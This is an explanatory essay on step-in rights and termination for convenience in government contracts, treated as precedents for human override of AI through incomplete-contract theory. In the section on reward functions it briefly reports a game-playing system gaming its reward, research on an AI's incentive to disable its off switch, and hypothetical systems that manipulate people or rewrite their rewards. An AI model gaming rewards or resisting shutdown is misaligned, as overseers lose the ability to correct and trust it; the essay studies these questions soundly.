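# Step-in rights and termination for convenience as precedents for human override of AI

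## What the two rights are, and why they are compared with AI override

Step-in rights and termination for convenience are powers that a customer can reserve when it hires a company to run a service or build a product. A step-in right lets the customer temporarily take over the company's work, usually after a serious failure. Termination for convenience lets the customer end the contract without alleging fault if it pays a defined settlement. Governments write one or both into outsourcing contracts, infrastructure partnerships and weapons purchases. People who deploy artificial intelligence reserve comparable powers to shut a system down, take back its work or replace it. Since 2018, some researchers have used the economic theory of contracts to ask who should hold authority over an AI system when it meets a situation its designers did not foresee.

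On 20 August 2018 the British Ministry of Justice stepped in to run Birmingham prison in place of the security company G4S, initially for six months, amid serious concerns about safety and decency. The two sides agreed to end the contract early, according to the UK government's *Birmingham prison contract ended* (2019), and G4S never got the prison back.

The US government used termination for convenience to end the Crusader, a self-propelled howitzer that the Army had been developing since 1987. The Army had wanted a 60-ton armoured gun to fight Soviet forces in Europe, and by 2002 that need had gone. The programme had also missed its weight targets, according to *Defense Acquisitions* (2008) by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress. But the government only had to judge that ending the contract was in its own interest, not prove that the contractor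 had failed. In June 2025 the Army used the same power to stop production of the M10 Booker combat vehicle, giving "current world events" as one reason in *Army to cease procurement of M10 Booker Combat Vehicles* (2025).

Each case involves a principal, who wants the work done, and an operator, who does it. The principal may be a private customer, a public authority or the people an AI system works for. The operator may be a contractor or the AI system itself. Many of the relevant contracts are public-private partnerships (PPPs). The term has no single internationally accepted definition, but the World Bank's *PPP Online Reference Guide* defines a PPP broadly as a long-term contract under which a private party provides a public asset or service, carries significant risk and management responsibility, and is paid according to performance. The British version was the Private Finance Initiative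 (PFI), whose contracts use the term "voluntary termination" for a no-fault ending by the authority.

GAO's *What Happens When a Government Contract is Terminated?* (2025) explains that most federal contracts in the United States give the government a right to terminate for convenience, and that the contractor has no equivalent. In its earlier report, GAO called this type of right "rare outside the world of federal government contracting". Without the right, a government that wanted to leave a contract early might have to breach it and pay damages. Termination for default is a separate procedure for contractors who have failed to perform.

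### Stopping an operation and keeping it running

A principal who is unhappy with an operation may want it to stop, or may want someone else to take it over and keep it running. Nobody had to go on building Crusaders after 2002, but a prison that still holds prisoners cannot simply close, so the ministry needed a governor and officers who could start work there at once.

Step-in clauses are meant for operations that have to continue. The Australian Department of Finance's *Step-in Rights*, a model clause with guidance for government buyers, explains that a buyer might include one when it needs the goods or services without interruption, cannot manage the risk of supplier failure in another way, and could get them from another supplier. The guidance adds that stepping in may let the buyer avoid terminating the contract. Because of the third condition, a customer who depends on a service every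 day and cannot get it elsewhere has a strong reason to want a step-in right but little prospect of using one.

The clauses match the two wants only roughly. A principal that terminates a contract for convenience may still need the service and have to find a replacement. According to GAO, the expenses that a termination settlement leaves out include awarding a replacement contract and maintaining old equipment that the cancelled product would have replaced. A temporary takeover can also become permanent, as it did at Birmingham.

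Stopping an operation takes comparatively little knowledge of it. In a federal termination, the contracting officer sends a written notice, and the contractor must stop the terminated work immediately. Running the operation takes staff, information and skill, and the principal may have hired the operator because it lacked them. Similarly, an AI system is easy to switch off if nobody relies on its output, but if it schedules a railway, someone still has to do the scheduling after it is switched off.

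### Why contracts leave gaps

Some of these difficulties arise because parties to a long contract cannot agree in advance on what each will do in every circumstance. A branch of economics starts from that fact. *Incomplete Contracts and Control* (Hart, 2017), the published version of a Nobel lecture, traces the work to the summer of 1983, when Oliver Hart and Sanford Grossman were trying to explain why one firm would buy another instead of signing a contract with it. Until then, economists' formal models had covered complete contracts, which specify what happens in every circumstance. Real contracts are ambiguous and omit important things, so Hart and Grossman asked who has the right to decide about whatever is missing.

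In *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership* (1986), Grossman and Hart distinguish specific rights, which the parties list in their contract, from residual control rights, which cover everything else. When listing every right costs too much, it may be best for one party to buy all the residual rights, and Grossman and Hart define ownership as that purchase. Hart developed the theory further with the economist John Moore.

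The lecture illustrates it with a power plant that locates next to a coal mine. The two owners sign a long-term contract that fixes the quantity, quality and price of the coal. The plant needs pure coal, but coal can contain many impurities, and the owners cannot fully specify purity in advance. Ten years later, ash turns out to be the impurity that matters. Coal with a lot of ash costs less to mine but more to burn, and the contract does not forbid it. The plant's owner can ask to renegotiate, but hauling coal from another mine would be very expensive, so the mine's owner can charge a high price for switching to cleaner coal. Economists call this the hold-up problem. A plant owner who expects it may decide not to build next to the mine.

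Once the plant's owner buys the mine, it holds the residual control right and can order low-ash coal and dismiss a manager who refuses. But the manager now has less reason to develop good ideas. A manager who owned the mine could put an idea into practice and keep the gains, while an employee needs permission and may lose much of the benefit to the boss. Because control strengthens the incentives of the side that holds it and weakens the other side's, the theory does not imply that the customer should always have it.

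Hart applies the same reasoning to prisons. American governments write elaborate contracts with private prison companies, covering food, hygiene, health care and education. But Hart, Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny argued in 1997 that these contracts were seriously incomplete on guards' use of force and the quality of personnel. A company can hire unqualified guards to save money without breaking its contract.

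Step-in and termination clauses are strictly specific rights, because the parties write them down, but they deal with the unforeseen much as a residual right does. A principal who can terminate for convenience does not need to have predicted the reason, and a principal who steps in temporarily gains the power to make decisions that the contract had left to the operator. The most similar arrangement in Hart's account comes from finance, where Philippe Aghion and Patrick Bolton modelled contracts in which control passes from manager to investor when things go badly. Venture capital deals often work this way. For example, the investor may gain control of the board if earnings fall below a set level. A step-in right with a performance trigger is similar, except that the principal normally expects to give control back.

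Hart acknowledges that buying the mine "would not be worth much" if the mine's manager is indispensable. The plant's owner could still give orders, but the manager could demand a huge raise for obeying them, because firing the manager would leave nobody able to run the mine. Ownership strengthens the owner's bargaining position only because managers are usually somewhat replaceable.

### From contracts to reward functions

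*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) connected contracts to AI by comparing the contract that guides a human agent with the reward function that guides an AI agent in reinforcement learning. A reward function assigns a value to every combination of situation and action, and training produces behaviour that scores well on it. That behaviour can be undesirable when the function differs from what people value. For example, OpenAI rewarded a system for points in a boat-racing game, expecting it to race. The system scored highly by circling around targets that gave points, and never finished the course.

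Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield treat such errors as routine and largely unavoidable, and they match their causes to those of incomplete contracts. Contract drafters and AI designers cannot think of every contingency, and they may decide that further drafting or engineering is not worth the cost. Drafters have no use for terms that no court could verify, just as designers have no use for rewards that nobody knows how to make a machine learn. Contract parties and designers may also leave gaps on purpose, planning to renegotiate the contract or revise the rewards when they know more.

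Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield acknowledge that the parallel is imperfect. A human contractor has interests of its own and bargains over the terms, whereas an AI system and its designer in principle share a goal, since the designer sets it. But if the designer specifies the wrong reward, the system does well by its own measure in a way that leaves the designer worse off, and the analysis of conflicting interests then applies. They call such systems "weakly strategic" and reserve "strongly strategic" for possible systems that could rewrite their own rewards, alter their hardware or manipulate people.

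If gaps are unavoidable, someone must have the authority to decide what happens in them. The economics alone does not justify giving that authority to a human. The standard result is that authority should lie with whichever party's uncontracted decisions matter more to the joint value. That party can be the agent, in which case the best arrangement is to sell the agent the firm. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield apply this result to the design of rewards. A system that tags photographs for a social network, for example, might also receive rewards that reflect advertising revenue or bad publicity, so that it bears more of the consequences of a mistake. The case for keeping authority with people needs another premise, for instance that they judge unforeseen situations better than the system's reward function does, or that the errors of a misspecified system are too harmful to leave uncorrected.

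Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's discussion of control rights draws on *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997), which distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, the effective control over decisions, which depends on knowledge. An owner who signs whatever the chief engineer recommends has formal authority but has largely lost real authority. Earlier work had asked when an AI system would have an incentive to disable its off switch. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest that the same analysis could cover the system's incentive to share the information a person needs to use the switch well. They also see a tension, drawn from Aghion and Tirole's model, between informing the overseer and keeping the prospect of intervention from disturbing the agent's performance. They describe their ideas about strongly strategic systems as speculative,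 since nobody knew how, or whether, such systems would develop.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield do not address step-in clauses or termination for convenience in this discussion of control rights, so treating those clauses as precedents for AI override extends their argument. The closest they come is a remark on renegotiation, that a strongly strategic system might need to be "bought out" of its original reward function, which faintly resembles a settlement paid to a departing contractor. Their main conclusion concerns the social setting of contracts. A worker paid only to carry boxes will still walk around a vase, because courts, customs and conscience supply terms that the contract omits. They argue that AI will need some way of reading such norms. This is a reason for caution in borrowing contract clauses, which were written for operators who can expect a court to enforce them.

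Other researchers have since applied the theory more practically. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (Miehling, Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2025) proposes designing residual control rights for AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision. Agents would keep routine choices and those that allow no time for consultation, such as evasive manoeuvres. People would keep strategic decisions, novel questions of value and anything with significant or irreversible safety risks. *Delegation Rights* (2026) adds the platform as a third party. A user may formally own the right to use an account, while the platform decides in practice whether a software agent may act there.

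In that arrangement the platform has the real authority, whatever formal rights the user has. Inside a company, the shift in authority can be harder to notice. According to *Behavioural feasible set* (2026), a system that lists the options and frames the trade-offs can gain real authority while managers keep the formal sign-off.

### When is a reserved right usable?

Override here means any act by which people stop, suspend, take over from or replace an AI system against its current course. It covers both wants described above, and a principal may be able to satisfy one but not the other. The question is when a reserved right of this kind is usable, meaning that its holder could exercise it and be better off than if they did nothing.

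A right can fail that test because its holder cannot exercise it in practice. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) lists what human reviewers need for their approval to offer real protection: adequate information, competence, time, and a practical ability to refuse or stop an action. Time is the hardest of these to provide when systems act quickly, and Miehling and colleagues leave open how an agent could hand a decision to a person early enough for them to understand it and act.

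A right can also fail because using it would make matters worse, or because its holder believes so. The US Air Force decided to terminate its contract for the C-130J cargo plane. It still had the legal right to do so when it reversed the decision, largely because officials estimated that termination would cost between $450 million and $1.7 billion. According to GAO, the Defense Department's inspector general reported that the estimate may have been too high.

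A right can also be useful without being exercised. The manager in Hart's coal mine obeys the order for cleaner coal because the owner could find another manager, and if the threat is credible the owner may never have to carry it out. An indispensable manager would also stay in the job, but because the owner could not find a replacement. An outsider could not tell the two cases apart by counting dismissals, since there would be none in either.

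## How a step-in works, from trigger to hand-back

A step-in clause must specify when the customer may take over, who runs and pays for the service in the meantime, and how the service goes back. The British government publishes a detailed version in the Model Services Contract, its template for complex services. The official guide to the template, the Cabinet Office's *Model Services Contract* (2025), describes the template as suitable for contracts worth more than £20 million and as a starting point for negotiation. The Australian Department of Finance's model clause is much shorter. In the British template, the principal is the "authority" and the operator is the "supplier".

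### Triggers and notice

The Cabinet Office's *Core Terms* (2025), which contain the template's main clauses, allow the authority to step in after any of six trigger events. The Cabinet Office's *Schedule 1 (Definitions)* (2025) lists them. One is any event that would let the authority terminate because of the supplier, such as insolvency or a critical performance failure. Another is a default that seriously prevents or delays an important part of the services. The other four are an emergency, a regulator's advice that stepping in is necessary, the authority's need to carry out a statutory duty, and a serious risk to health, safety, property or the environment. None of these four requires a breach by the supplier, so an authority may be able to step in when it has no grounds to terminate for default.

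Suppose a government department has hired one company to run its payroll and its IT helpdesk, and the payroll starts to fail. The department must send a step-in notice that states which services it wants to control, what action it will take, what event triggered the step-in, and whether it blames the supplier. The notice also gives a start date, an expected duration and any need for access to the supplier's premises. The department must predict, as far as practicable, how its takeover will affect the supplier's other work, so it needs to know a good deal about how the payroll runs and connects to the helpdesk before it takes over. The clause sets no maximum duration for a step-in.

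The supplier can block a step-in by showing that the failure would not have happened without something the authority did, such as sending the wrong staff records. The supplier must give notice within ten working days of becoming aware of the problem. The authority also cannot step in over a failure caused by force majeure, meaning an event outside the parties' control, while the event lasts. Both exceptions are fair to the supplier, but the parties may argue over whether they apply just when the authority wants to act quickly.

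Under the Australian clause, the customer can step in as long as there has been a default and it thinks stepping in is necessary to keep the goods or services coming. The supplier can also ask the customer to step in, but must give a reasonable cause. Australian company law may restrict the right in an insolvency, so the department tells buyers to get legal advice before using it.

The Australian Department of Finance treats the clause as optional. Buyers regularly include it in high-risk or long contracts, and the department recommends considering it under the three conditions described earlier, one of which is that another supplier is available. The department calls the clause "basic" and says it lets the customer suspend the contract while obtaining the goods or services. More complex takeovers need different wording. The clause is therefore better suited to a customer who can buy elsewhere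 for a few weeks than to one who would have to run the supplier's operation.

### Running the service and paying for it

Once the step-in begins, the department runs the payroll itself or with the help of another company. It may take any other steps it reasonably believes the takeover requires. The supplier is no longer responsible for the payroll but keeps running the helpdesk. The department must keep records of what it does, share information with the supplier, and act reasonably to limit the supplier's costs.

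A takeover would be difficult without the supplier's help. The Australian clause obliges the supplier to give "all reasonable assistance" and to follow the customer's directions. The British step-in clause has no equivalent, although the step-in notice can cover access to premises. The British template extends the step-in right to the most important subcontracts unless the authority agrees otherwise, which matters when a subcontractor does most of the work.

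Stepping in also moves risk to the authority. While the department runs the payroll, it cannot deduct from the supplier's charges for poor payroll performance. The supplier can also claim an adjustment to its charges if it can show that the takeover damaged the helpdesk or caused a missed milestone.

If the supplier normally charges £1 million a month and the department spends £300,000 a month running the payroll, the department pays the supplier £700,000, less any deductions for the helpdesk. The supplier usually bears its own costs. But if the department steps in because of an emergency or a regulator's advice, it must reimburse the supplier's reasonable extra expenses. It must also reimburse them if it steps in because of a safety risk or a statutory duty and the supplier's default was not the main cause.

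A drafting error makes this division of costs unclear. The cost clause refers to the triggers by letter, from (c) to (f), but the published list uses the letter (a) twice and stops at (e). A department that copied the template without correcting it could end up in a dispute over which step-ins it has to pay for.

The Australian customer stops paying for the suspended services and can recover reasonable costs above that saving. If the suspended service cost $100,000 a month and the replacement costs $130,000, the customer can claim $30,000 a month from the supplier. The British clause allows the authority to deduct its costs from the charges but does not cover any costs above them. In either country, a claim against an insolvent supplier may be worth little.

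### Handing the service back

To end the takeover, the British authority sends a step-out notice listing the actions it has taken and giving a planned end date. At least 20 working days before that date, the supplier must submit a step-out plan for resuming the service and meeting the contract's requirements. If the authority rejects the plan, it must give reasons, and the supplier then revises the plan. The authority must not withhold approval unnecessarily, but it does not have to return the service until it is confident that the supplier can handle it.

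When the authority rejects a supplier's plan, the step-in clause provides for another revision, but it sets no limit on the number of revisions and no final deadline. If the supplier never produces an acceptable plan, the authority has to keep running a service it had meant to run only temporarily. It can end this by terminating the contract, either for default, if it has grounds, or for convenience, by paying compensation. The Birmingham prison takeover also ended in termination, though by agreement.

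Handing back is simpler under the Australian clause. The customer withdraws its step-in notice once it reasonably believes that the problem has ended or the supplier can manage it, and that the supplier can otherwise meet its obligations. The supplier must then resume work by the date in the withdrawal notice. The clause requires no plan, so the customer has less evidence that the supplier is ready. Stepping in does not affect the customer's right to terminate.

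### Lenders come first in private finance contracts

Step-in is more complicated under the Private Finance Initiative because more parties have a claim on the operation. The authority signs the main contract with a project company, which exists only to deliver that project. The company borrows from lenders and hires subcontractors to build, maintain and clean the hospital or school. If the project company fails, the subcontractors may still be able to do their work, and the authority may want to keep them.

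Direct agreements, which connect parties that would otherwise deal with each other only through the project company, are meant to make that possible. In its agreement with the authority, a subcontractor promises not to end its contract immediately if the company stops paying, and it allows the authority to take the company's place. The authority's agreement with the lenders gives them time to rescue the project before the authority can terminate. The lenders also have their own agreements with the subcontractors. The main contract can give the authority a separate right to step in. For example, the Ministry of Defence (2011) included step-in and step-out clauses in its standard PFI agreement.

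The lenders go first because an early termination puts their loans at risk. This can also help the authority, because the lenders may replace the company's managers or put in new money. The National Infrastructure and Service Transformation Authority (NISTA), which advises British public bodies on PFI contracts, says in its *Summary of the guidance* that loan agreements usually set default thresholds below those in the PFI contract so that lenders can act early. It adds that lenders often become involved too late, and that their loan-monitoring teams may lack the capacity or skills for a complicated dispute. Lenders may also prefer to close the company and recover what money they can.

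NISTA's *Navigating the risks of PFI project distress* (2024) gives an example timetable for what happens after an authority issues a termination notice for the company's default, though the periods vary between contracts.

| Day | What happens | What the authority can do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The authority issues a termination notice. | The contract continues for now. |
| By 30 | The lenders receive notice of the company's liabilities. | It waits for the lenders. |
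| Up to 90 | The lenders decide whether to step in, transfer the contract to another company, give notice that too few bidders exist to retender it, or do nothing. | It cannot terminate unless the lenders confirm that they will not step in or transfer the contract. It cannot yet take over the subcontracts. |
| About 90 | If nobody rescues the project, the PFI contract ends. | Its own period to decide begins. |
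| Up to 105 | The service subcontracts await a decision. | It may take the company's place in them. |
| After 105 | Subcontracts that the authority has not taken over should end. | It can sign new contracts with the same providers, find others or do the work itself. |

If the authority issues its notice on 1 March, the lenders have until 30 May and the authority then has until 14 June. The wait can be much longer if the lenders step in, fail to rescue the project and step out again, because the authority's 15 days begin only when the contract ends.

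### Why authorities often do not step in

NISTA advises authorities that step-in under direct agreements often does not happen. Whoever takes the project company's place in a subcontract must take on everything the company already owes under it. Because the lenders have the first right to step in, that debt can grow before the authority gets its turn.

Suppose a hospital's project company owes a maintenance contractor £200,000 a month and stopped paying two months before the termination notice. If the hospital could step in on the day of the notice, it would inherit a debt of £400,000. But it has to wait three months while the lenders decide, and if the contractor works unpaid during that time, the debt reaches £1 million. If the hospital then uses all of its own 15 days, it inherits about £1.1 million, and maintenance continues to cost £200,000 a month.

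The hospital may already have paid for some of that maintenance through its regular payments to the project company. If the company becomes insolvent, the insolvency practitioner who takes control can pass the company's cash, including money meant for subcontractors, to the lenders. NISTA warns that service providers may then go unpaid for several months or stop work. In that case the hospital could pay twice for the same maintenance.

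The hospital might do better to let the old subcontract end and hire the same contractor on new terms. Even at £250,000 a month, the extra £50,000 a month would take 22 months to add up to the £1.1 million debt. The contractor might demand its arrears before signing, which would remove much of the saving, and a hospital with no other contractor available would have little power to refuse. But if the hospital can get maintenance without taking on the debt, stepping in would not leave it better off, and in that sense the right is not usable.

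The lenders also keep their claims against the subcontractor for breaches before the takeover, even after the PFI contract ends, and those claims rank ahead of the authority's. The hospital might therefore depend on a subcontractor that the lenders are suing. NISTA tells authorities to work out in advance which direct agreement takes priority at each stage, and whether they need to negotiate further rights with lenders and subcontractors to keep services going.

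### Milder forms of intervention

Customers can often get much of what they want without stepping in. Under the British template, a supplier in serious default usually has to submit a rectification plan that explains the cause and proposes a remedy. Once the authority accepts the plan, it cannot terminate for that default unless the plan fails or another ground for termination arises.

As a stronger measure, the authority can require the supplier to appoint a remedial adviser, an outside expert who watches the supplier's staff at work, gathers information, reports to the authority and recommends changes. It can do this when a trigger event has occurred or seems likely. Cabinet Office guidance lists triggers such as a default that seriously delays the services, or performance that has fallen 75% of the way to a critical failure. The supplier proposes candidates, but the authority can choose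 the adviser if it has approved nobody within ten working days.

The supplier must give the adviser access, cooperate, pay the adviser's fees, and carry out reasonable recommendations that the authority has approved. Because the supplier continues to run the service, it remains responsible for the results. In return, for 60 working days, the authority cannot terminate for default over the same problem. If the supplier obstructs the adviser, or the problem remains at the end of that period, the authority gains a right to terminate. The step-in clause does not give the authority this right if the supplier never produces an acceptable step-out plan.

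NW Firecontrol, which runs a control room for four fire authorities in north-west England, hired Frequentis to supply and support the system that dispatches fire crews. Their *Deed of Contract* (2025) is based on the Model Services Contract and keeps the milder remedy, the remedial adviser. But it marks step-in rights "Not used" and removes termination for convenience. The deed gives no reason. NW Firecontrol may have doubted that it could maintain specialised dispatch software without Frequentis, or Frequentis may have negotiated the clauses out.

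New Zealand lawyers Blythe, Pilkington and colleagues (2025) similarly report in *Technology and Outsourcing 2025* that, across their market, customers and suppliers agree on "soft" step-in rights far more often than full ones. A soft right lets the customer make recommendations and work with the supplier after a significant failure. According to Chambers' *Technology and Outsourcing 2025* (2025), customers in Britain may also seek a right to appoint another company to manage or supervise a failing service. These are lawyers' impressions of their own markets, given without figures.

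In private finance projects, an authority can sometimes pay subcontractors directly instead of taking over their contracts. The hospital in the example could pay the maintenance contractor £200,000 a month for the three months the lenders have to decide. This £600,000 would keep the contractor working, and the hospital would avoid formally taking on the company's older debts. But if the PFI contract then ends and the hospital cannot deduct the £600,000 from any compensation it owes, it may have to bear that sum on top of its other payments. NISTA therefore advises authorities to check with lawyers whether they can make such payments and what the risks are.

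### Arguments over full step-in rights

Customers ask for full step-in rights because other remedies, as Chambers points out, may let them claim money for an underperforming service without fixing it. A department whose payroll has stopped needs someone to pay its staff this month, and damages a year later will not do that. The British template also covers emergencies in which the supplier has done nothing wrong and the authority may have no grounds to terminate for default.

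Some lawyers advise against insisting on step-in rights and doubt that customers can use them. *A step-in to the unknown*, the law firm Bristows' commentary on the High Court case Secret Mode v Victura, warns that these rights can be extremely challenging to exercise and that customers rarely exercise them. It advises customers to consider how much time and bargaining power they will use negotiating the clause. A concession on price, service levels or access to information might be worth more.

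Step-in rights have become standard in outsourcing, particularly in regulated industries such as financial services. In the abstract of a paper on JD Supra, a legal publishing site, lawyers at Morrison & Foerster find that customers often include the rights as boilerplate without considering what is practical. They also argue that changes in technology and service delivery have left the traditional approach out of date. Shared systems are one difficulty, because a supplier that serves hundreds of customers from one software platform cannot let one of them take control without affecting the rest.

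The argument against full step-in rights is strongest where the customer has no staff who know the service and no other supplier. Such a customer would probably benefit more from a remedial adviser with early access to the operation than from a right to take it over. A customer that could bring in a replacement team within days has better reason to bargain for the full right, provided it also secures the supplier's help and a way out if the hand-back fails.

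## How termination for convenience works and what it costs

A customer who cannot usefully take over an operation may end the contract instead. US federal agencies can do this with little legal risk, and they owe the contractor nothing for the profit it expected on work it never did. British authorities can also end a private finance contract without alleging fault, but they must repay the project's debt and compensate its investors for their expected returns. In both countries, a customer who still needs the work also has to pay someone else to do it.

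### From the Civil War to the standard clause

The American right dates from the end of the Civil War, when the Navy suspended work on steam machinery it no longer needed, even though its contracts gave it no express right to do so. In *United States v. Corliss Steam-Engine Co.* (1876), the Supreme Court upheld the Navy's power to suspend the contracts and settle with the company. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Terminating Contracts for the Government's Convenience* (2015), the Court saw this power as inherent in the government's authority to make contracts. The Court warned of "serious detriment to the public service" if department heads lacked it.

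After the First World War, the Court instead relied on a statute that had authorised the President to cancel contracts. It held that companies impliedly accepted this condition when they dealt with the government. Procurement regulations later required agencies to include a termination clause in their contracts. In *G. L. Christian & Associates v. United States* (1963), the Court of Claims read the clause into a contract that had omitted it, so an agency that forgets the clause can usually still terminate.

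The government has to pay something when it terminates a contract for convenience. As the Congressional Research Service points out, there would arguably be no binding contract if one side could end it without paying. Companies would also be less willing to work for the government, which might then pay higher prices for worse goods.

The main rules are in Part 49 of the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), which governs most federal purchasing. In April 2025 President Trump ordered a rewrite of the whole regulation. The Department of Energy's *Part 49* gives the rewritten text, which puts much of the guidance into plainer English but keeps the April 2012 wording of the standard clause for fixed-price contracts. The government may terminate all or part of the work if the contracting officer, the official responsible for the contract, determines that this is "in the Government's interest".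 The regulation does not define that interest.

Some contracts follow other rules. The government's property leases often have no termination-for-convenience clause because landlords can refuse it. These leases typically let the government leave only after a fixed number of months. A separate part of the regulation covers purchases of ordinary commercial products.

### What a contractor must prove

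Courts have accepted many reasons for termination. An agency may no longer need the goods, or it may have made a mistake in awarding the contract. It may have fallen out with the contractor, found the work too expensive, or decided to have its own employees do it. The contractor may have performed well in any of these cases.

For a time, the courts seemed likely to demand more. In *Torncello v. United States* (1982), the Navy had promised maintenance work to one company, knowing that another would do it for less, and then gave all the work to the cheaper company. When the first company sued, the Navy argued that it had in effect terminated the contract for convenience. The Court of Claims ruled against the Navy. Under the leading opinion, the government could use the clause only if circumstances had changed since it signed the contract, so an agency could not terminate over a problem it had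 known about from the start.

In *Krygoski Construction Co. v. United States* (1996), the Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit abandoned the requirement of changed circumstances. The Army's engineers had hired Krygoski to demolish buildings at an abandoned airfield in Michigan. After finding far more asbestos than they had expected, they ended the contract to seek new bids. The court held that a contracting officer's decision to terminate is conclusive unless the contractor shows bad faith or a clear abuse of discretion. It kept the result in *Torncello* but read the case much more narrowly, as holding that the government cannot use the clause to escape a contract it never intended to honour.

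Few contractors can meet the *Krygoski* test. The Congressional Research Service's *The Government's Broad Power to Terminate Procurement Contracts* (2025) explains that courts presume officials act in good faith and require clear and convincing evidence to the contrary. They have generally looked for animus towards the contractor or an intent to injure it. To decide whether an official abused their discretion, courts also consider whether the termination had a reasonable basis, how much discretion the official had, and whether the official broke any law or regulation.

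A contractor won in *Sigal Construction Corp. v. General Services Administration* (2010). Sigal was working on several construction projects for the agency when an official gave part of its work to another company. The Civilian Board of Contract Appeals, which hears disputes with civilian agencies, held that an agency cannot terminate for convenience merely because someone else would charge less for work it still wants done. Sigal could therefore claim the profit it had expected.

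*Sigal* and *Krygoski* are hard to distinguish clearly, since the Army in *Krygoski* also ended a contract over cost and looked for another company. One difference is that the Army had found the job was larger than planned, while the agency in *Sigal* wanted the same work done for less. An agency can end a contract because it has become too expensive, but it takes a risk if its only reason is a cheaper offer.

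The right also protects an agency that wrongly terminates a contractor for default. If the contractor shows that it was not in default, or had a valid excuse, the standard clauses treat the termination as one for convenience. The agency then owes a settlement but not damages for breach.

The Navy terminated its contract for the A-12 stealth attack aircraft for default in 1991, and the contractors stood to repay more than a billion dollars in progress payments. They challenged the decision, and the two sides did not settle until 2014. Defence officials told GAO that default is so hard to prove that they often terminate for convenience instead. A termination for convenience therefore does not show that the contractor performed well.

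### From notice to settlement

The contracting officer's written notice identifies the clause, the date and the work affected. The contractor must stop that work, place no new orders for it and end the related subcontracts. If some of the work cannot safely stop at once, the contractor must tell the officer, who can let it continue to protect people or equipment, or to avoid ruining valuable half-finished work.

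The contractor must also hand over what it has made if the officer asks for it. Under the standard fixed-price clause, this includes unfinished parts and the plans, drawings and information that the government would have received at the end of the contract. These can help a replacement company start, although they do not include the experience of the people who produced them. Under commercial contracts, however, the contractor keeps the unfinished goods.

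An agency cannot easily reverse a termination. It can reinstate the work only if it still needs the work, would benefit from reinstatement and has the contractor's written consent. By then the contractor may have dismissed its workers and sold its materials.

Under the 2025 text, the contractor has 120 days to list its leftover materials and one year to submit its claim. The two sides then negotiate. If they cannot agree, the contracting officer decides the amount. The contractor can appeal that decision unless it missed the claim deadline without asking for more time.

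In June 2026 the FAR Council, which writes the regulation, proposed much shorter deadlines. Greenberg Traurig's *RFO Rulemaking Proposes Shorter Deadlines for Contractors to Submit Termination Settlement Proposals* (2026) reports that contractors would have 90 days to submit a claim and 60 days to list their materials. Contractors who need more time to submit the claim would have to ask for it within the first 60 days. Audits of large claims, now compulsory, would depend on the officer's assessment of risk. The Council says the change would reduce delays.

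The proposed 90-day deadline could also have the opposite effect. A contractor has to settle with its subcontractors before it knows what to claim, and Inside Government Contracts' *FAR Council Proposes 90-Day Deadline for Termination Settlement Proposals* (2026) warns that a rushed contractor may submit incomplete figures or add estimates to protect itself. Officials would then spend more time on corrections and disputes. The law firm Wiley's tracker, *FAR Overhaul Rulemaking* (2026), lists proposed rules from June and September 2026 but no final rule.

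### The settlement formula

The settlement for a fixed-price contract covers the cost of the work done, a reasonable profit on that work, and the costs of ending the contract, such as preparing the claim, negotiating with subcontractors, and storing or disposing of materials. The contractor receives no profit on the costs of ending the contract or on work it never did.

Suppose an agency agrees to pay $100 million for a new records system, then terminates the contract after the contractor has spent $36 million. The settlement covers that $36 million, a 10% profit on it ($3.6 million), and $4 million for the costs of ending the contract, for a total of $43.6 million. If the agency no longer needs the system, terminating saves it $56.4 million.

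If the agency still needs the system and another company will finish it for $70 million, the total comes to $113.6 million, which is $13.6 million more than the original price. Ending the first contract accounts for $4 million of the extra cost. The other $9.6 million is the difference between the replacement's $70 million and the $60.4 million of the original price that the first contractor had not yet earned. Switching contractors saves money only if the replacement charges less than $56.4 million.

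A replacement contractor may charge more because it has to learn the half-built system and accept responsibility for someone else's mistakes. It may also charge more because it knows the agency has few alternatives. In this example, the agency can afford the settlement, but replacing the contractor makes termination expensive.

The agency has usually paid for some of the work already. If it had made $25 million in progress payments, it would owe only another $18.6 million at termination. The $25 million should not affect its decision, because that money is spent whether it continues the contract or terminates it.

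The formula pays less to a contractor that was heading for a loss. Suppose the contractor would have needed another $74 million to finish, so that its total costs would have reached $110 million on a $100 million contract. It then receives no profit, and the agency reduces its costs by the ratio of the price to the total cost:

$36 million × (100 ÷ 110) = $32.7 million

Adding the $4 million for ending the contract gives a settlement of $36.7 million, almost $7 million less than before. Without this adjustment, a contractor losing money on the job could do better from termination than from finishing it.

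The regulation also caps the settlement at the contract price, but the costs of ending the contract don't count toward the cap, so a late termination can cost the agency more than letting the contractor finish. In the example, it would cost more once less than $4 million of work remained.

A contractor that proved the agency had terminated in bad faith could claim its expected profit on the remaining work, about $5.5 million at the same 10% rate. That is well below the $13.6 million extra cost of replacing the contractor lawfully. For an agency that still needs the system, the cost of a replacement is therefore a bigger obstacle to termination than the damages it might owe.

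### What eight cancelled weapons cost

In 2008 GAO examined eight contracts that the Defense Department had terminated after 1995, each worth more than $100 million, and found that none had cost more to end than to complete. It was investigating a common complaint in the defence world that ending a weapons contract costs more than completing it. The figures below are in millions of dollars, and the final column gives the difference between price and settlement as a share of the price.

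| Contract | Price | Settlement | Difference |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Comanche helicopter | 6,586 | 2,739 | 58% |
| Tri-Service Standoff Attack Missile (TSSAM) | 2,838 | 2,474 | 13% |
| Crusader howitzer | 1,874 | 1,663 | 11% |
| B-1B bomber defence upgrade | 282 | 258 | 9% |
| Land Warrior | 134 | 122 | 9% |
| Tomahawk missile improvement | 240 | 231 | 4% |
| Smart Target Activated Fire and Forget | 163 | 157 | 4% |
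| Space and Missile Tracking System | 204 | 203 | 0.5% |

The savings were mostly small. Apart from the Comanche, no termination saved more than 13% of the price, and on the space tracking contract the government saved about $1 million out of $204 million. Most of these terminations came after the government had committed to nearly all the spending. GAO advised deciding early, because costs build up and delay almost always increases the settlement.

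The true savings may have been larger, because seven of the eight contracts reimbursed the contractor's costs instead of fixing a price. Their prices were therefore estimates that might have risen if work had continued. But eight defence contracts from one period cannot show what happens in other settings, such as a hospital or an IT department.

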